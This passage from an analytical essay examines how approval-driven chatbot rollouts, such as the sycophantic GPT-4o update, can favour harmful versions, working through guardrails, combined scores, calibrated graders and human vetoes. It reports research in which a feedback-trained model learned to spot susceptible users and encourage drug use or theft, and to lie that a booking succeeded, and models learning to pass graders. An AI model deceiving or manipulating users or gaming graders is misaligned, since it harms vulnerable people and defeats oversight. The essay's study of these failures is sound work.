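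A metric that favors a harmful version will also count against a safer one. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating, and experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer. In October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If GPT-4o brought more people back each day, a rule that allocated traffic by daily use would have moved users back to GPT-4o.

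### When the harm is what wins the ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings can make a model learn to target users it can exploit. They repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, toward replies that simulated users liked. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that a failed ticket booking had gone through. In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. After retraining, the model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

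The targets in the experiment were fairly easy to recognize because the background information included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Five months later, the GPT-4o update showed that ratings could push a product with hundreds of millions of users toward flattery. But OpenAI's account describes a general change in behavior and gives no sign that the model singled out susceptible people.

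An adaptive rollout chooses between finished versions instead of training them, but it can reward the same behavior. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a new version raises approval among them from 60% to 95% by telling them what they want to hear. Everyone else's approval is 60% for both versions, so overall approval rises by 0.7 points. Thompson sampling gives the new version about 84% of traffic after 10,000 ratings of each version, and 99.9% after 100,000 of each. The new version wins because of its effect on the susceptible minority, whereas in the earlier examples a version won despite failing a minority.

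Separate rules for each group would not help the susceptible 2% either. A separate rule protects people who write in Vietnamese because it responds when fewer of them get help. But a separate rule for the susceptible group, if steered by approval, would send practically all of them to the version that harms them after only about 200 ratings of each version.

### Guardrails, combined scores and steering by harm

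A company can add a measure of harm to the decision if it has one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Suppose it could count every harmful conversation immediately and without error. The table shows how several policies would treat HH after 10,000 conversations on each version. Its traffic shares assume Thompson sampling, results that match the true rates, and no link between approval and harm in individual conversations.

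| Policy | What happens to HH |
|---|---|
| Steer by approval alone | Gets 99.8% of traffic |
| Guardrail that blocks a statistically significant rise in harm | Passes 87% of the time |
| Guardrail that requires the 95% interval to exclude a rise of 0.05 points | Passes 2.5% of the time |
| Combined score, one harm cancels 10 approvals | Gets 95% of traffic |
| Combined score, one harm cancels 100 approvals | Gets 31% of traffic |
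| Steer by harm alone | Gets 20% of traffic |

The first guardrail usually misses the problem because the expected counts are only 20 harmful conversations with HH and 15 with the old version. The second almost always blocks HH, but about 85% of the time it would also block a version that did no extra harm. With so little data, the company can make one of these mistakes less likely only by making the other more likely.

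A combined score subtracts w times the harm rate from the approval rate. HH leads by 2 points on approval and does 0.05 points more harm, so it stays ahead until w exceeds

0.02 / 0.0005 = 40.

Someone therefore has to decide whether a crisis is worse than losing 40 thumbs-up ratings. Most people would say it is, but a high weight makes the score noisy, because a few chance events can outweigh thousands of ratings. With w = 100, the company would need about 310,000 conversations per version for an 80% chance of showing that HH scores lower. That is more than the 110,000 needed to compare harm alone, because HH's higher approval partly offsets its harm in the score. A guardrail doesn't need such a weight, because no amount of approval can make up for a breach.

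Steering by harm alone would at least shift traffic toward the less harmful version on average. But in about 18% of such tests, HH would by chance have fewer harmful conversations than the old version, and the rule would send it more traffic. The rule would also favor a chatbot that avoided harm by refusing to answer.

### Automated graders

One way to deal with the shortage of data is to score a common behavior that leads to harm. If sycophantic replies had risen from 5% to 10%, a grader that recognized them reliably would have needed only about 430 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. This check was feasible because Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. But it covers only the behavior that someone thought to grade, and it is useful only if the grades predict harm.

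This is again the surrogacy condition, with the grade as S. The company uses past conversations with known outcomes to learn how often conversations with each grade lead to harm, which Persson and colleagues call the calibration function. It then applies that function to the grades of both versions and takes the difference between the results.

Suppose that harm followed 5% of replies graded as bad in the past and 0.05% of the rest. The old version gets a bad grade for 2% of its replies and the new version for 1%. The calibrated harm rates are about 0.15% and 0.10%, so the new version looks safer. But suppose it also keeps people chatting late into the night, which the grader does not score, and this raises harm after the other 99% of replies to 0.15%. Its true harm rate is then

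0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.15% ≈ 0.20%.

The grader's scores have shown harm falling by a third when it actually rose by a third. In simulations by Persson and colleagues, the calibrated estimate missed about 40% of any effect that did not act through the surrogate.

The method also requires *comparability*, meaning that a given grade must predict the same outcome now as it did in the calibration data. This can fail within months. A Meta reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with human annotators on 60.8% of interactive comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 51.3% of those from December, barely better than chance. After the team added the December data, agreement on that batch rose to 66.9%.

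Training a model against a grader can also break comparability, because the model learns what the grader will pass. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

A grader may also give the same reply different marks on different runs. With a simple linear calibration, this noise shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

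R = V / (V + σ²/K),

where V is the variance of the real differences between replies, σ² the variance between runs, and K the number of runs averaged. If V and σ² are equal, a single run halves the effect, while ten runs preserve 91% of it.

Even careful calibration can recover only part of the human effect. In the Upworthy headline data, the two best methods recovered 62% and 68% of it, though the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

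A company can test surrogacy on past versions by comparing predicted and actual outcomes. A clear mismatch refutes surrogacy, but even after a good match it may fail for the next version, which may do harm in a new way. Persson and colleagues therefore recommend a small human pilot when the treatment is novel or a wrong launch would have serious consequences.

### People who can block a launch

The tester who sensed that HH was off had noticed a problem that did not show up in any metric. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let such judgments block a launch. This is the only one of these remedies that can address a problem nobody has defined in advance.

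How well this works is unclear. Testers were right about HH, but OpenAI has not published how often they have had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be fine. Vague unease is also easy to overrule when the numbers look good and competitors are gaining. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that, three months after the update, OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The promise also did not specify how strong a warning has to be to stop a release, and GPT-5.1 Instant was released despite weak evidence against it.

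In an adaptive rollout, a veto also has to come before the traffic moves. The company could cap a new version at 5% of users until reviewers have read a sample of its conversations, including some from its heaviest users. The cap would also slow the release of good versions, but without it, a rule that reallocates traffic each night could give HH nearly all the traffic before reviewers finished reading.

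### Harm that arrives after the decision

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it takes time to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of about 0.2 standard deviations. A test with about 390 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, so even a small company could run one. But the company would have to wait three weeks and then ask people about their lives, because the drop would not show in chat logs. A rule that recalculated the traffic split every night from user approval could have moved nearly everyone to the harmful version by then.

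Predicting the late outcome from early grades requires two surrogates. The grade must stand in for an early outcome, such as how someone feels after a conversation, and the early outcome must stand in for the late one. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind both surrogates must hold. For a harm as rare as a psychotic episode, the company may have too few past cases to check whether the early outcome predicts the late one. An adaptive rule would then have almost no evidence to act on during a rollout.
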